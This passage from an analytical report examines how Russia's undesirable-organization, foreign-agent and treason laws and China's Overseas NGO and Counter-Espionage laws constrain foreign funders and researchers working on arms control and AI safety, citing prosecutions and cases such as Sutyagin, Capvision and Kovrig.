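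Many of MacArthur's former grantees had presumably thanked it on their websites, in books or in reports, and a ban could have exposed them to similar fines. Leaving early may have protected them, but it also meant that the Russian state didn't have to make a formal decision, justify it and defend it in court. However, no organization had won such a case by 2023, so MacArthur probably gave up little by leaving before it could bring one.

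The threat of prosecution can still lead an organization to close. In November 2026 the Prosecutor General's Office warned the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, that it might be the next organization designated undesirable. Wikimedia's Russian branch had already announced in late 2023 that it would dissolve because it feared prosecution, according to UNN's *In Russia, they have targeted Wikipedia*.

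The restrictions also affected Russian donors. In 2015 Russia listed the Dynasty Foundation, businessman Dmitry Zimin's charity, as a foreign agent. He and his son Boris then founded the Zimin Foundation, which supported independent education, journalism and science. Prosecutors banned it in August 2025, alleging that it had given money to people involved in extremism and terrorism, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia declares charitable Zimin Foundation ‘undesirable organisation’* (2025). Dynasty and its successor might have replaced some of the Western money for independent research. But the foreign-agent law drove them out of Russia, and the undesirable-organization law then made it dangerous to take their grants.

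### From foundations to universities and think tanks

The register grew slowly at first. The EUAA reports that it listed 269 organizations by early October 2025, and that prosecutors had added 65 of them in 2024 and 74 since January 2025. That leaves about 130 for 2015 through 2023.

Announcements since then bring the total above 300. They include most of the universities discussed below, 15 organizations announced on 10 September 2026, and 11 more that Vedomosti's *Минюст пополнил список нежелательных организаций 11 объединениями* (2026) reported on 30 October. The true figure is probably much higher, because at prosecutors' 2025 pace the register would have reached about 375 by the end of October 2026.

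Research bodies now make up a noticeable part of Russia's list of undesirable organizations. By April 2024 it included Chatham House in London, the Wilson Center in Washington, Central European University and Bard College. Prosecutors also banned the Carnegie Endowment in 2024. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) was added on 20 March 2025. DGAP counted 27 German institutions among the 207 then on the list and called the bans part of a strategy to suppress independent research.

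Prosecutors then turned to American universities, banning Yale in July 2025. They complained that its World Fellows Program had trained Russian opposition leaders, including Alexei Navalny, a fellow in 2010. The program had also accepted Elvira Nabiullina, who now heads Russia's central bank. Prosecutors also accused Yale of preparing legal arguments for seizing frozen Russian assets. Harold Koh, a former dean of Yale's law school, thought this might refer to an article he had written in a personal capacity, according to the Yale Daily News.

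Russia's ban on George Washington University in late 2025 also began with a single unit. Iglesias (2025) reported in *Russia labels GW as ‘undesirable’ organization, citing program’s claims about Ukraine war* that prosecutors objected to the Russia Program at the university's school of international affairs. But the ban covers the whole university. A Russian physicist who works with an engineer there is therefore taking a risk because of what people in another department wrote.

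Trefilova (2026), in *‘Admission Is Now a One-Way Ticket’*, counted at least 18 Western universities, educational alliances and programmes on the register. The latest were Tufts University and its Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, which prosecutors banned at the end of March 2026 for supporting Ukraine and allegedly spreading "unreliable information about Russia". They had banned the University of California, Berkeley, earlier that month.

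The ministry listed the Russian-American Science Association on the same day as Berkeley. The association is much less famous and connects Russian-speaking scientists in the United States. Denis Vavaev of Liberty Forward, an advocacy group, thought its listing would hurt Russian science more than the loss of Berkeley. He may well be right, because a scientist can find another university to visit, but an association like this holds many of the personal contacts that lead to such visits.

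Individual campaigners have influenced some of these choices. Andrei Lugovoy, a member of parliament, said that prosecutors had banned Yale at his request and that "every sixth undesirable organization" was on the list because of him. He has an interest in exaggerating, but Trefilova also reports that complaints by Alexander Ionov, head of the Anti-Globalization Movement, led to several bans, including Bard's in 2021. A foreign institute therefore cannot protect itself just by avoiding subjects the foreign ministry dislikes, because a politician seeking publicity may target it anyway.

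The law still affects Russian scholars who have left the country. Former teachers at the Moscow School of Social and Economic Sciences, one of the universities that MacArthur had helped to develop, founded a Faculty of Liberal Arts and Sciences in Montenegro. Russian prosecutors banned it in August 2026, according to Meduza's *They left Russia to keep teaching* (2026). Students living in Russia may now risk prosecution if they enrol.

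### Publishing, studying and meeting colleagues abroad

The law does not define what counts as taking part in a banned organization's activities, so a Russian scholar can't easily tell what a ban forbids. The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, warned in 2016 that the wording could cover "virtually any action".

Russian courts have read the law broadly. In September 2020 a magistrate in Omsk fined a man named Vinnik 5,000 roubles for his work with the Ukrainian World Congress, partly because he had represented it in court in a challenge to its ban. A year later another magistrate fined him 7,000 roubles because the Congress's website still listed him as a vice-president and he had joined video calls about its activities. A court might view an online planning meeting for a joint study in much the same way.

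Publishing has led to more fines recently. Russian courts issued a record 178 fines for involvement with banned organizations in 2024, more than in the previous two years together. Of these, 81 concerned independent media, and those fined were mainly contributors, including outside experts. Meduza and The Moscow Times are both on the register, so a physicist who comments on missile treaties for either of them risks a fine. Writing a paper for DGAP is probably at least as risky, since a paper is a larger contribution than a comment.

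Sharing other people's work can also be an offence. Courts have fined people for links and reposts, and a Russian student at Central European University told Trefilova that even passing on a call for applicants counts as distributing banned material. A cautious scholar would stop posting a banned institute's reports and remove old links to it.

Studying at a banned university can involve taking part in its activities and paying it money. Anatoly Vyborny, deputy chair of the security committee in the lower house of parliament, warned that paid study at Yale could lead to administrative or criminal penalties. Mikhail Zygar, an exiled journalist and Yale fellow, thought Russia would probably not punish former students retroactively. Neither opinion is legally binding. Liberty Forward estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 Russians could face legal risks over banned educational institutions, and says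 the number may be higher.

One applicant abandoned plans to study in Germany after the Justice Ministry listed the German Academic Exchange Service as undesirable. Russian officials are promoting China as an alternative. About 20,000 Russians study there, 20% more than in the previous academic year.

Conferences are harder to judge because, as McBride pointed out in 2015, a person could accept an invitation from a lawful organization without knowing that a banned one was also involved. This is a practical problem for arms-control experts, since track-two dialogues often have several sponsors. A careful participant would have to check every sponsor against the register before travelling, and again before mentioning the meeting online.

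Courts have relied on indirect evidence to find such a connection. In March 2021, police broke up a forum for local councillors in Moscow and detained participants. Courts later convicted 33 of the people who took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights. The participants argued that a private individual had booked and paid for the venue, but the courts held that she was acting for Open Russia Civil Movement, a banned British organization. They based this on a police officer's report about the organization's social media accounts.

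The 2015 law also allows Russia to refuse entry to foreigners who take part in a banned organization's activities. A DGAP analyst may therefore be unable to visit Moscow, and a Russian colleague risks a fine for meeting the analyst at a DGAP event in Berlin. The two could still meet at a conference run by a third organization that prosecutors have not banned.

None of the prosecutions described here concerned an arms-control paper or a scientific conference. Prosecutions are also few compared with the number of people at risk. The EUAA, citing the UN rapporteur, reports at least 152 administrative cases, 25 new criminal cases and 37 convictions between mid-2024 and mid-2025. A Russian scholar who attended one seminar at a banned institute would probably not go to prison. But after a first fine, which is at most 15,000 roubles (about €150), a second offence can lead to a criminal case, and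 few people would take that risk to attend a workshop.

The bans are only one reason for the loss of contact. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Yale ended its partnership with Moscow State University and reduced its work with the Skolkovo business school. Michael Cappello, a former director of the World Fellows Program, expected the ban to have a "limited logistical impact" because many students and professors had already withdrawn. But the bans make it harder to resume cooperation, because a Western university would now have to ask its Russian partners to risk prosecution.

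## China's Overseas NGO Law and police approval of foreign funding

Under China's Overseas NGO Law, a foreign foundation that wants to pay for work in mainland China must first find an official Chinese body that will take responsibility for it. The foundation or the Chinese body must then register or file with the police before the money arrives. A Chinese researcher who knowingly takes the money without those steps risks detention.

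The law covers foundations, social groups, think tanks and other non-profit, non-governmental organizations from outside the mainland, including those from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. It sets no minimum size, so a small think tank comes under the same rules as a large foundation. The definition does not cover companies, governments or individuals who give their own money, though other Chinese rules may apply to them.

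Article 3 allows overseas NGOs to work on the economy, education, science and technology, culture, health, sport, environmental protection, and poverty and disaster relief. The list omits security and foreign policy, but an omitted field is not necessarily forbidden. Although the Beijing police's English translation makes the list look complete, the Chinese text, which ChinaFile prints beside an English version, includes the word *deng*, which usually means "and so on".

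Article 5 bars overseas NGOs from threatening China's security or reunification, harming its "national and social interests", or carrying out or financing political activities. The law doesn't define political activities, whereas Russia's 2022 law makes clear that they include trying to influence foreign policy. A Chinese specialist who wants a foreign grant for a paper on what Beijing should offer in arms talks therefore can't tell from the law whether the police would treat the paper as research or as political activity.

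### Why the police took charge

China's Ministry of Civil Affairs oversees domestic NGOs, but the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, oversees foreign ones and wrote the Overseas NGO Law. In *Securitizing Overseas Nonprofit Work in China*, Sidel traces this arrangement to 2014, when the new National Security Commission told the Ministry of Public Security to quickly design a system for controlling foreign nonprofits. Sidel is an American law professor who once worked in China for a funder, the Ford Foundation.

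The ministry had a draft within a year. The Standing Committee of China's legislature passed the law on 28 April 2016 by 147 votes to one, with one abstention, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Managing the Activities*.

The choice of ministry reflects the leadership's view of foreign NGOs. ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* concludes from Party and government discussions that officials saw them mainly as a security issue and only secondarily as a civil society issue. They openly linked the law to other security laws from 2014 to 2016, such as the counter-terrorism law. In *Mark Sidel on China's Oversight of Foreign NGOs*, Kuo (2025) and Sidel discuss how the Arab Spring and the "colour revolutions" that brought down several post-Soviet governments contributed to this view.

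### Opening a representative office

An overseas NGO that wants a continuing presence in China must open a representative office. To do so, it needs public-benefit aims, the legal capacity to bear civil liability, and more than two years of real work abroad. It also needs the consent of a professional supervisory unit, a Chinese state body that will oversee the office's work.

Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), written by lawyers who advise such organizations, calls getting a supervisory unit's consent the primary bottleneck. The law gives the police 60 days to decide on a registration but sets no deadline for the supervisory unit. According to the paper, potential supervisory units worry about liability for what a foreign non-profit does. A unit that consents takes on duties it could avoid by refusing. It must guide and oversee the office,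 comment on its annual report and help the police investigate it, and Article 51 makes officials liable if they neglect their duties.

Once a unit agrees, the organization has 30 days to apply to the police. It must show where its money comes from and prove that it has premises. It must supply the chief representative's CV, with evidence or a statement that he or she has no criminal record. The police may ask outside experts to assess the application. If they approve it, they issue a certificate that specifies the office's scope of work and the area where it may operate. The office uses the certificate to register for tax and open a bank account. It may not raise donations in China.

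The office then has to repeat a cycle of paperwork every year:

- By 31 December it sends the supervisory unit a plan for the next year, including projects and spending. After the unit agrees, the office has ten days to file the plan with the police.
- By 31 January it sends the unit a report on the past year, with accounts that a Chinese firm has audited.
- By 31 March it sends that report, with the unit's comments, to the police for an annual inspection. It must also publish the report on the police's website.

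An office can't file its plan without its supervisory unit's approval, so it must get that approval again every year. The annual cycle also suits a research group less well than a nurse-training charity, which can describe next year's courses in December. A research group may not know in December what its most important question will be in June, and the law allows changes to the plan only in "special circumstances".

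### Carrying out a temporary activity

An overseas NGO without an office in China can carry out a temporary activity with a Chinese partner unit. The partner unit must be a state body, an official mass organization, a public institution (which includes most universities) or a social organization. Companies and individuals do not qualify, so a foundation can't use this route to pay an individual researcher directly.

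The partner unit does most of the paperwork. It obtains whatever approvals state rules require and files with the local police 15 days before the activity begins. The filing includes proof of the NGO's legal status, a written agreement between the NGO and the partner unit, the activity's purpose, place, dates, budget and source of money, and the approvals.

All money for use in China must go through the partner unit's bank account. The unit must account for it separately and spend it only on the stated purpose. Within 30 days of the activity's end, the NGO and the partner unit must both report to the police on what they did and how they spent the money.

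A temporary activity may last at most one year, and continuing it requires a new filing. This limit covers every temporary activity. It has its own paragraph in the Chinese text, but the English translations put it in a sentence about disaster relief, which makes it seem to apply only to emergencies. A three-year study therefore needs at least three filings, and a funder cannot be sure in the first year that the later ones will be accepted.

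On paper, this route requires a filing but not police approval. But the police can tell the partner unit to stop if they think the activity breaks Article 5, and the partner unit needs its own approvals before it can file. Sidel calls the result a licence, which seems fair. This route is still the easier one, and Morgan Lewis recommends it for building a record with a body that might later agree to supervise an office.

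### Taking money outside the two routes

An overseas NGO that has used neither route may not work in mainland China. Article 9 also forbids it to pay anyone to work there on its behalf, even "covertly", so sending the grant through an intermediary does not obviously help. Article 32 forbids organizations and individuals in China to take such an NGO's money or act as its agent.

Article 46 sets the same penalties for both sides. The police can stop the activity, confiscate illegal gains and property, and issue warnings to the people directly responsible. In serious cases they can detain those people for up to ten days. Chinese recipients are punishable only if they acted knowingly, so a professor who believed the university had filed the project has a defence, at least in principle.

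| Conduct | Main penalties in the law |
| --- | --- |
| Working outside the registered scope, missing an annual plan, using the wrong bank account | Warning or order to stop; confiscation; loss of the certificate or a ban on the activity in serious cases |
| Working, paying or receiving money without registration or a filing | Ban or order to stop; confiscation; up to 10 days' detention in serious cases |
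| Political activities, illegally obtaining state secrets, spreading "rumors" or other harmful information | Loss of the certificate or a ban on temporary activities; up to 15 days' detention |

The police impose the detention themselves. They can also enter offices, copy documents and inspect bank accounts, but they need a court to freeze an account. The authorities can deport foreigners who break the law or order them to leave the country.

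An organization may not return for five years if it loses its registration or if the police stop it from working without one. For the offences in the table's last row, the ministry can also bar an overseas NGO permanently by putting it on an "unwelcome list".

These penalties are much lighter than the Russian ones. The longest detention under the Chinese law is 15 days, whereas taking part in an undesirable organization's work in Russia can bring up to four years in prison. However, Article 52 of the Chinese law leaves anything that amounts to a crime to criminal law, which allows far longer sentences.

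### Article 53 and the universities

Under Article 53, overseas schools, hospitals, research institutes in natural science and engineering, and "academic organizations" follow other "relevant regulations of the State" when they cooperate with Chinese bodies of the same kinds. They are still liable if they breach Article 5.

According to Sidel, the article was the only significant change to the draft before it passed. Chinese universities and research bodies did not want all their foreign projects to go through the police, and they already had a separate channel under the Ministry of Education and the State Council, China's cabinet. The article was a compromise that kept that channel.

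Article 53 does not define an academic organization. The research institutes it lists are in natural science and engineering, so an institute that studies foreign policy would have to qualify under some other heading. The list also omits foundations. The article seems to apply when an American university runs a joint laboratory with a Chinese one, but probably not when an American foundation pays the Chinese university for the same laboratory. It is unclear whether it covers a joint laboratory that two universities run with a foundation's money, because it does not mention the source of funds.

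Sidel argued in 2021 that Article 53, which foreigners sometimes called a "carve-out", had never been one and that the police ministry had reduced it to almost nothing. He reports that in 2018 and 2019 the ministry held meetings and training sessions across the country to bring universities into the Overseas NGO Law's system. Universities then wrote rules requiring several levels of Party and academic approval, plus a security review, even for small projects. By his account, they now face both educational and police controls instead of a choice between them.

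Sidel doesn't name the universities or say how many adopted such rules, and he was writing during the pandemic, when exchanges were already rare. His description of the trend is credible, but a foreign university can't use it to predict what a particular Chinese partner will require. The uncertainty remained in December 2025, when Kuo's interview with him included a segment on "the Article 53 problem".

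### Whether the official catalogue includes security or AI

The Ministry of Public Security publishes a catalogue of fields and projects for overseas NGOs, with the supervisory units for each. China Development Brief translated the first edition, issued in December 2016. It has no entry for national security, arms control, nuclear policy or AI. It does mention conflict diamonds, under quality inspection, and work safety, which it calls "safe production". These are the nearest entries to AI safety work:

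| Field | Relevant projects | Possible supervisory units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and technology | Policy research on innovation; research on trends in science and technology; advanced technology programmes | Ministry of Science and Technology; China Association for Science and Technology; State Administration of Foreign Experts Affairs |
| Information and communication | Research and exchange on information and communication theory | The industry and information ministry; the State Internet Information Office |
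| Higher education | Joint research; academic dialogue; staff exchanges | Ministry of Education; Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security |

Provincial branches of these bodies can also act as supervisory units.

The ministry revised the catalogue in April 2019. The new edition has 237 projects, over 40 more than the first, according to China Development Brief's *List of fields of activity and supervisory units for overseas NGOs*. Conventus Law (2019) lists 11 new categories, five of them environmental. None of the 11 concerns security, arms control or AI, although one of the added projects might. For an organizer of dialogues, the most useful addition is "friendly exchanges with foreign countries". The new supervisory units include the Communist Party's International Liaison Department, which handles relations with foreign parties, and the Chinese People's Association for Friendship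 with Foreign Countries.

In practice, bodies outside the catalogue can also supervise foreign NGOs. ChinaFile's *Professional Supervisory Units in 2019* (2019) found seven bodies or groups of bodies that were not on the new list but were supervising foreign NGOs in July 2019. They included provincial foreign-affairs offices, the Chinese Association for International Understanding and a foreign-policy think tank, the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. These look like the most plausible supervisory units for arms-control work. The science ministry or the China Association for Science and Technology would fit technical AI safety research better. All of these are reasonable places to ask, but this does not show that any of them has agreed to supervise such work.

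AI policy could also fit several fields. Under the ministry's notes in ChinaFile's *2019 Professional Supervisory List*, an organization should choose one supervisory unit according to its main field, and that unit may consult the others. Conventus Law points out that nobody has defined "main field". The ambiguity can cause delay, but it may also let an organization that one unit has turned down describe its work differently and try another.

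Provinces can publish their own versions of the list. The Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau issued versions in 2017, 2021 and October 2024. A foundation that plans to work in Beijing should check the 2024 list before concluding that its field is missing.

### Amendments and new rules up to 2026

The law seems to have changed only once, in November 2017. A Japanese translation from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, updated in March 2026, lists no later amendment. The 2017 change was part of a package that revised eleven laws, including the accounting law. It probably changed the original requirement that representative offices hire accountants with Chinese qualifications, but not the two routes. In April 2026, Morgan Lewis reported no new national amendment, and there is no sign of one since.

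The newer rules are local and meant to attract foreign organizations. In January 2025, Pudong, a district of Shanghai, introduced a scheme to help economic and technology organizations find a supervisory unit. The scheme also lets them charge "reasonable fees" for non-profit activities if they have completed the filing.

Lin-gang, a special economic area within Pudong, went further in January 2026. Its own authorities can act as the supervisory unit for technology organizations and most economic ones. They also offer to refund half of some costs, up to 2 million yuan for global events, and to make it easier for researchers to use the international internet. Organizations still setting up their offices can also get subsidies for temporary activities.

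The change in Lin-gang may be the most important since 2017 for foreign groups that do technical AI research, because it creates a supervisory unit with a reason to accept them. But the national law, including Article 5, still applies there in full. It is unclear whether the Lin-gang authorities would treat research on AI policy as technology.

### What a funder can predict in Russia and China

Russia lists recipients, usually after they have received the money, and bans funders by name, whereas China requires approval before any money moves. Funders therefore face a different kind of uncertainty under each law.

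| | Russia: foreign agent | Russia: undesirable organization | China: overseas NGO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the state decides | At any time, often after the grant | At any time, without a hearing | Before the work begins, and again every year |
| What a funder can know in advance | The grant is legal, but the ministry may list the recipient | Whether prosecutors have banned it yet | Whether a supervisory or partner unit has agreed |
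| What happens if it guesses wrong | The recipient takes on the label, the reports and the risk of prosecution | Russian partners must break off contact or risk prosecution | Usually a refusal or delay; punishment if the parties go ahead anyway |

The Chinese arrangement has an advantage for funders worried about their grantees. A Russian institute that legally accepted a grant in 2011 could have to register as a foreign agent in 2013 if it kept taking the money. In China, the usual consequence of proposing an unacceptable project is that it doesn't happen. The Chinese law also applies only to activities in mainland China, whereas Russia's bans extend to what Russians do abroad.

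Refusals are hard to learn from. The police must announce the offices they register, but the law does not require anyone to publish failed applications, or a supervisory unit to explain its refusal. It also provides no way to challenge that refusal. A foundation looking for precedents can find the organizations that succeeded, but can't see how many others tried.

Even after consent, the police can stop an activity that they have on file, and the broad wording of Article 5 gives them plenty of grounds. Ye and Heiss (2024), in *Enforcing Boundaries*, note that research on many countries finds a gap between the laws on foreign NGOs and the way governments apply them. They study China as a case where the state wants both to restrict such organizations and to use them. If that is right, a funder will learn more by finding out how useful its work is to a particular ministry than by rereading the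 statute.

The two countries' methods also overlap. China can use its unwelcome list to ban an organization by name, as Russia does. Once the Russian ministry has listed an institute as a foreign agent, it can forbid a research programme in advance, which is similar to the Chinese approach.

The Chinese government defends the law on the grounds that it ended a legal grey area. Under Article 1, the law is meant to protect overseas NGOs' legitimate rights as well as regulate them, and Article 4 provides for legal protection of their lawful activities. The argument has some merit, because a registered office has a bank account and a recognized legal status, and its foreign representatives can use its certificate to get work permits.

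Critics answer that the law made the procedure clear but left the outcome to official discretion. Sidel (2020), in *It Just Got Harder to Make a Difference in China*, predicted months of anxiety as thousands of organizations tried to work out what the new rules meant for them. The catalogue and the ministry's procedural guide have since cleared up many of those questions. It is harder to answer his later complaint that the system favours work the government already wants and leaves little room for anything else.

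Which side is right depends on the work. The catalogue lists cataract operations and the health authorities that may supervise a charity paying for them, but it has no entry for independent research on arms control. A foundation that wants to fund such research can also no longer operate without a clear legal status, and it now needs the consent of a state body that can decline.

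## Treason, secrecy and espionage laws applied to experts who work with foreigners

Laws on treason, state secrets and espionage determine what researchers in Russia and China may tell a foreign funder, even if a Russian institute has registered as a foreign agent or a Chinese university has filed the project with the police. These laws carry much longer sentences than the rules on foreign funding. In Russia, breaking the foreign-agent rules can bring two years in prison, while treason can bring a life sentence. An expert may therefore refuse a legal grant because it involves conversations with the funder.

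### Igor Sutyagin and the British consultancy

Russia prosecuted Igor Sutyagin, an arms-control researcher, over his contact with foreigners long before it had a foreign-agent law. Sutyagin studied nuclear weapons at the Institute for US and Canadian Studies, a state academy institute in Moscow. He had co-written a reference book on Russia's strategic nuclear forces with Eugene Miasnikov and others at the Moscow physics institute's centre.

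The Federal Security Service (FSB) arrested Sutyagin in October 1999 over reports he was paid to write for Alternative Futures, a consultancy in Britain. Prosecutors said the firm was a front for American intelligence. He said he had no access to secrets and had compiled the reports from newspapers and other open sources.

A court in Kaluga sent the case back to investigators in 2001 instead of reaching a verdict. A Moscow jury convicted him of treason in April 2004, and the judge sentenced him to 15 years. Russia released him in 2010 in an exchange for Russian agents caught in the United States, after he signed an admission of guilt that he said was false. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that his trial was unfair, but it did not decide whether he was a spy.

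Relying on open sources is a weaker defence under Russian law than it sounds. Espionage includes passing state secrets to foreigners, but also collecting other information on the instructions of a foreign intelligence service, for use against Russia's security. If prosecutors can persuade a court that the client was an intelligence front, the material doesn't have to be secret. Even a researcher who is careful about sources may have no way to check who is behind a small foreign firm.

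MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation were much easier to identify than Alternative Futures, so the case does not show that their grantees faced the same danger. Such prosecutions were also rare. Team 29, a group of Russian lawyers who defended people in these cases, counted roughly 100 convictions for treason and espionage between 1997 and 2017, or about five a year. But the work at issue, selling a foreign client an analysis of published material on weapons, was fairly ordinary in this field.

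### The wider definition of treason

In November 2012, four months after Putin signed the foreign-agent law, Russia also widened its definition of treason. According to SOVA Center (2012), a Moscow research group, the old article covered espionage, passing on state secrets, and "other assistance" to a foreign state or organization in hostile activities against Russia's external security. The new article dropped the requirement that the activities be hostile and covered security in general rather than only external security. It also named financial, technical and advisory help as forms of assistance, and it added international organizations to the foreign ones already covered (The Moscow Times, 2012).

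The change matters here because policy experts mainly offer advice. Human Rights Watch warned that officials could apply the new wording to people who had routine discussions with foreign counterparts. The FSB had defended the amendment by saying that foreign secret services were actively using foreign organizations, including non-governmental ones, to harm Russia, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia New Treason Law Threatens Rights* (2012).

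The definition of treason covers advice only if it helps a foreign state or organization in activities against Russia's security, so advising an American foundation on missile inspections is not treason in itself. But prosecutors ban organizations as "undesirable" on the grounds that they threaten Russia's security or constitutional order, so a Russian who advises a banned think tank is working for a body that the state has already described in terms similar to the definition of treason.

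Putin's spokesman said in 2012 that the amendments to the treason law could be adjusted if "problem areas" arose, but later changes made the law harsher. On 27 February 2022, three days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the Prosecutor General's Office warned that helping a foreign state act against Russia's security, whether with money, advice or in other ways, could be treason. In April 2023 Russia raised the maximum sentence for treason from 20 years to life, according to EUAA's *Treason*.

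A lawful grant gives little protection against a treason charge. Even if an expert discloses the funding by registering as a foreign agent, prosecutors can still argue about how the funder used the advice.

### Confidential cooperation

Article 275.1 of the criminal code, which Russia added in July 2022, requires even less, because the accused need not have handed anything over. It punishes Russians who establish or maintain confidential cooperation with a foreign state, a foreign organization or an international organization in order to help it in activities they know to be directed against Russia's security. The penalty is three to eight years in prison, and the amending law also lets courts confiscate property for the offence (Государственная Дума, 2022).

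The criminal code article does not specify which actions count as illegal cooperation (The Moscow Times, *Russia Makes Latest Arrest for 'Cooperating With Foreign State'*, 2022). This is a problem for researchers because much ordinary academic contact is confidential. Referees' reports are usually private, researchers share drafts under embargo, and people at track-two dialogues often promise not to quote one another. Prosecutors would still have to show a harmful purpose, but they could fairly easily show that the contact was private.

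The first person arrested under this article, Pavel Pishchulin from Penza, had nothing to do with arms control. He had twice worked for the prison service and had appeared in a web series about a penal colony, according to Mediazona's *Russia’s “treason‑lite” law. How FSB jails people for corresponding with foreigners* (2025). He received five years for corresponding with an undercover FSB officer posing as a Ukrainian. Russian Life (2025), summarizing Mediazona's research, reports 101 cases by September 2025, at least some based on similar stings. The article therefore produced about as many cases in three years as treason and espionage together produced convictions in two decades, although not every case ends in a conviction.

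Declaring a grant openly may help somewhat, because it is hard to accuse an institute of hiding foreign income that it reports to the Justice Ministry every quarter. But the reports do not cover every email between its staff and the funder, and prosecutors could base a case on those emails.

### Sixty topics that are not secret

In autumn 2021 the FSB published a list of 60 military and space topics that are not state secrets but that, in its view, foreigners could use against Russia. A 2020 change to the foreign-agent rules had made the list necessary. According to Reuters, the change allowed the state to designate people as foreign agents if they deliberately gathered military or military-technical information that could serve a foreign government or organization.

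The first item on the list is assessments and forecasts of Russia's military-political and strategic situation, according to Current Time, which describes a security institute's daily work fairly well. The Moscow Times' *Russia Makes Covering Military Corruption News Grounds for ‘Foreign Agent’ Status* (2021) adds the size, weapons, deployment, training and structure of the armed forces. Nobody can write much about arms control without such facts. Meduza's *Russian FSB approves new list of information* (2021) reported that the list also covers military tenders and problems that hold back the space agency Roscosmos. Rusbankrot's *FSB specified the disclosure of which information may become a ground* (2021), which relied on another Russian news site, mentions weapons development that uses artificial intelligence.

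The consequence of sharing information covered by the FSB's 2021 list is foreign-agent status, not prison. AP reported in *Russia lists topics that other states shouldn’t know about* (2021) that the list covered information given to foreign individuals and institutions as well as governments. Turning down grants therefore does not protect a researcher who sends an unpaid commentary on missile deployments to a colleague abroad. The FSB replaced the list in November 2022, shortly before the new foreign-agent law took effect, so researchers can no longer rely on the 2021 version.

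### China's Counter-Espionage Law

China revised its Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023, and the revision took effect on 1 July. The earlier law already covered people who stole, bought or illegally provided state secrets or intelligence for foreigners. The revision added other documents, data and materials related to "national security and interests". Foreign governments and businesses expressed strong concern about this wording, according to *諜戰升溫 陸稱稀土、AI遭竊密 美英反控 北京才是最大間諜*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

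China's definition of espionage covers acts by spy agencies and by other overseas institutions, organizations and individuals, as well as the Chinese people who collude with them, so a foundation or university could fall under it. If the conduct is not serious enough for a criminal case, the authorities can detain someone for up to 15 days and impose a fine. Under criminal law, giving state secrets or intelligence to foreigners can bring a sentence of up to life in prison, or death if the harm is especially grave.

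A police filing under the Overseas NGO Law covers a project's purpose, partners and budget. It does not clear the data the researchers collect, and the official who accepts it may know very little about the subject. A professor with a properly filed grant has not taken unapproved money, but could still face an espionage charge over data in a paper's appendix.

### Capvision and paid expertise

In May 2023 Chinese state television showed officers searching offices of Capvision, a consultancy based in Shanghai and New York. Capvision ran an expert network, charging clients, many of them foreign investors, for conversations with specialists whom it paid for their time. According to the broadcast, it had received over $70 million from overseas companies in more than 2,000 transfers between 2017 and 2020. The authorities said that some of its clients had close links to foreign governments, militaries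 and intelligence services, and that Capvision had used high pay to get sensitive information from Chinese experts.

State television also described a senior researcher at a state-owned company, surnamed Han, who had consulted for the network. A court sentenced him to six years in prison for giving state secrets and intelligence to foreigners. The account came from the authorities, so outsiders can't tell whether Han sold real secrets or only industry knowledge that any experienced employee would have.

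The Overseas NGO Law did not apply to the case, because Capvision was a business and its clients were companies. Capvision was legally established in China, but that did not protect it or its experts. A foundation that pays a Chinese specialist for an interview or a short memo makes a similar kind of payment, though usually a much smaller one and for a different purpose. The year after the raids, the state security ministry warned that foreign spy agencies used consulting to obtain state and commercial secrets, according to Cai, in *China’s spy agency warns foreign groups are using consulting ‘as a cover’*.

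### Michael Kovrig

State security officers detained Michael Kovrig in Beijing on 10 December 2018. He was a Canadian diplomat on leave who worked from Hong Kong for the International Crisis Group, a non-profit that publishes analysis of conflicts.

Two days after Kovrig's detention, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang said that the Crisis Group was not registered in China under the Overseas NGO Law, and that its staff were breaking the law if they were working there. He did not say that this was why officers had detained Kovrig.

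Other officials made the espionage allegation. The authorities first said they were investigating Kovrig for endangering national security. They later accused him of stealing state secrets and intelligence, and prosecutors charged him with spying in June 2020. A Beijing court tried him behind closed doors in March 2021 but had not announced a verdict when he left the country. Kovrig and the Crisis Group denied the allegation.

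Nine days before China detained Kovrig, Canadian police had arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of Huawei, at the request of the United States. The Canadian government called Kovrig's detention arbitrary and linked it to Meng's arrest. China denied taking hostages, but it released him on 24 September 2021, the same day that Meng left Canada after a deal with American prosecutors.

The Overseas NGO Law can't explain Kovrig's detention, because it allows at most ten days for working without registration and he was held for more than 1,000. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Meng's arrest was the main reason. If so, a registered office would probably not have kept him out of prison, though Lu would have had one less accusation to make. As a diplomat on leave, Kovrig was also an easier target for a spying charge than an academic would have been.

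### The ministry's warnings to scholars

China's Ministry of State Security regularly publishes cautionary stories about spies as a deterrent. The stories leave out full names and most details that would let anyone check them, but they still show researchers what the ministry wants them to worry about. Jamestown Foundation's *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* concludes that the stories cast suspicion on scholarly exchange.

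In May 2025, Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, reported the case that most resembles a foreign grant. According to *State security authorities disclose espionage case involving Chinese scholar providing sensitive data* (2025), a university scholar gave sensitive data to a foreign non-governmental organization in exchange for chances to publish in well-known international journals. Later that month, the ministry said that spies visited universities under the guise of academic exchange or joint research and offered money or academic perks (Global Times, 2025).

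A case from June 2026 shows that a signed contract offers little protection. A scientist surnamed Zhang, who had worked on a secret project during his doctorate, took a research post abroad and agreed to advise an investment consultancy. The consultants first asked academic questions, and he signed an agreement. They later asked about his earlier research, and he revealed some internal details, partly because he felt bound by the agreement. He broke off contact after returning to China and eventually told his employer. According to the ministry's account on Guangming Online, the consultants were spies, but it decided not to hold Zhang liable, citing his report, his ignorance of who they were and the lack of serious harm.

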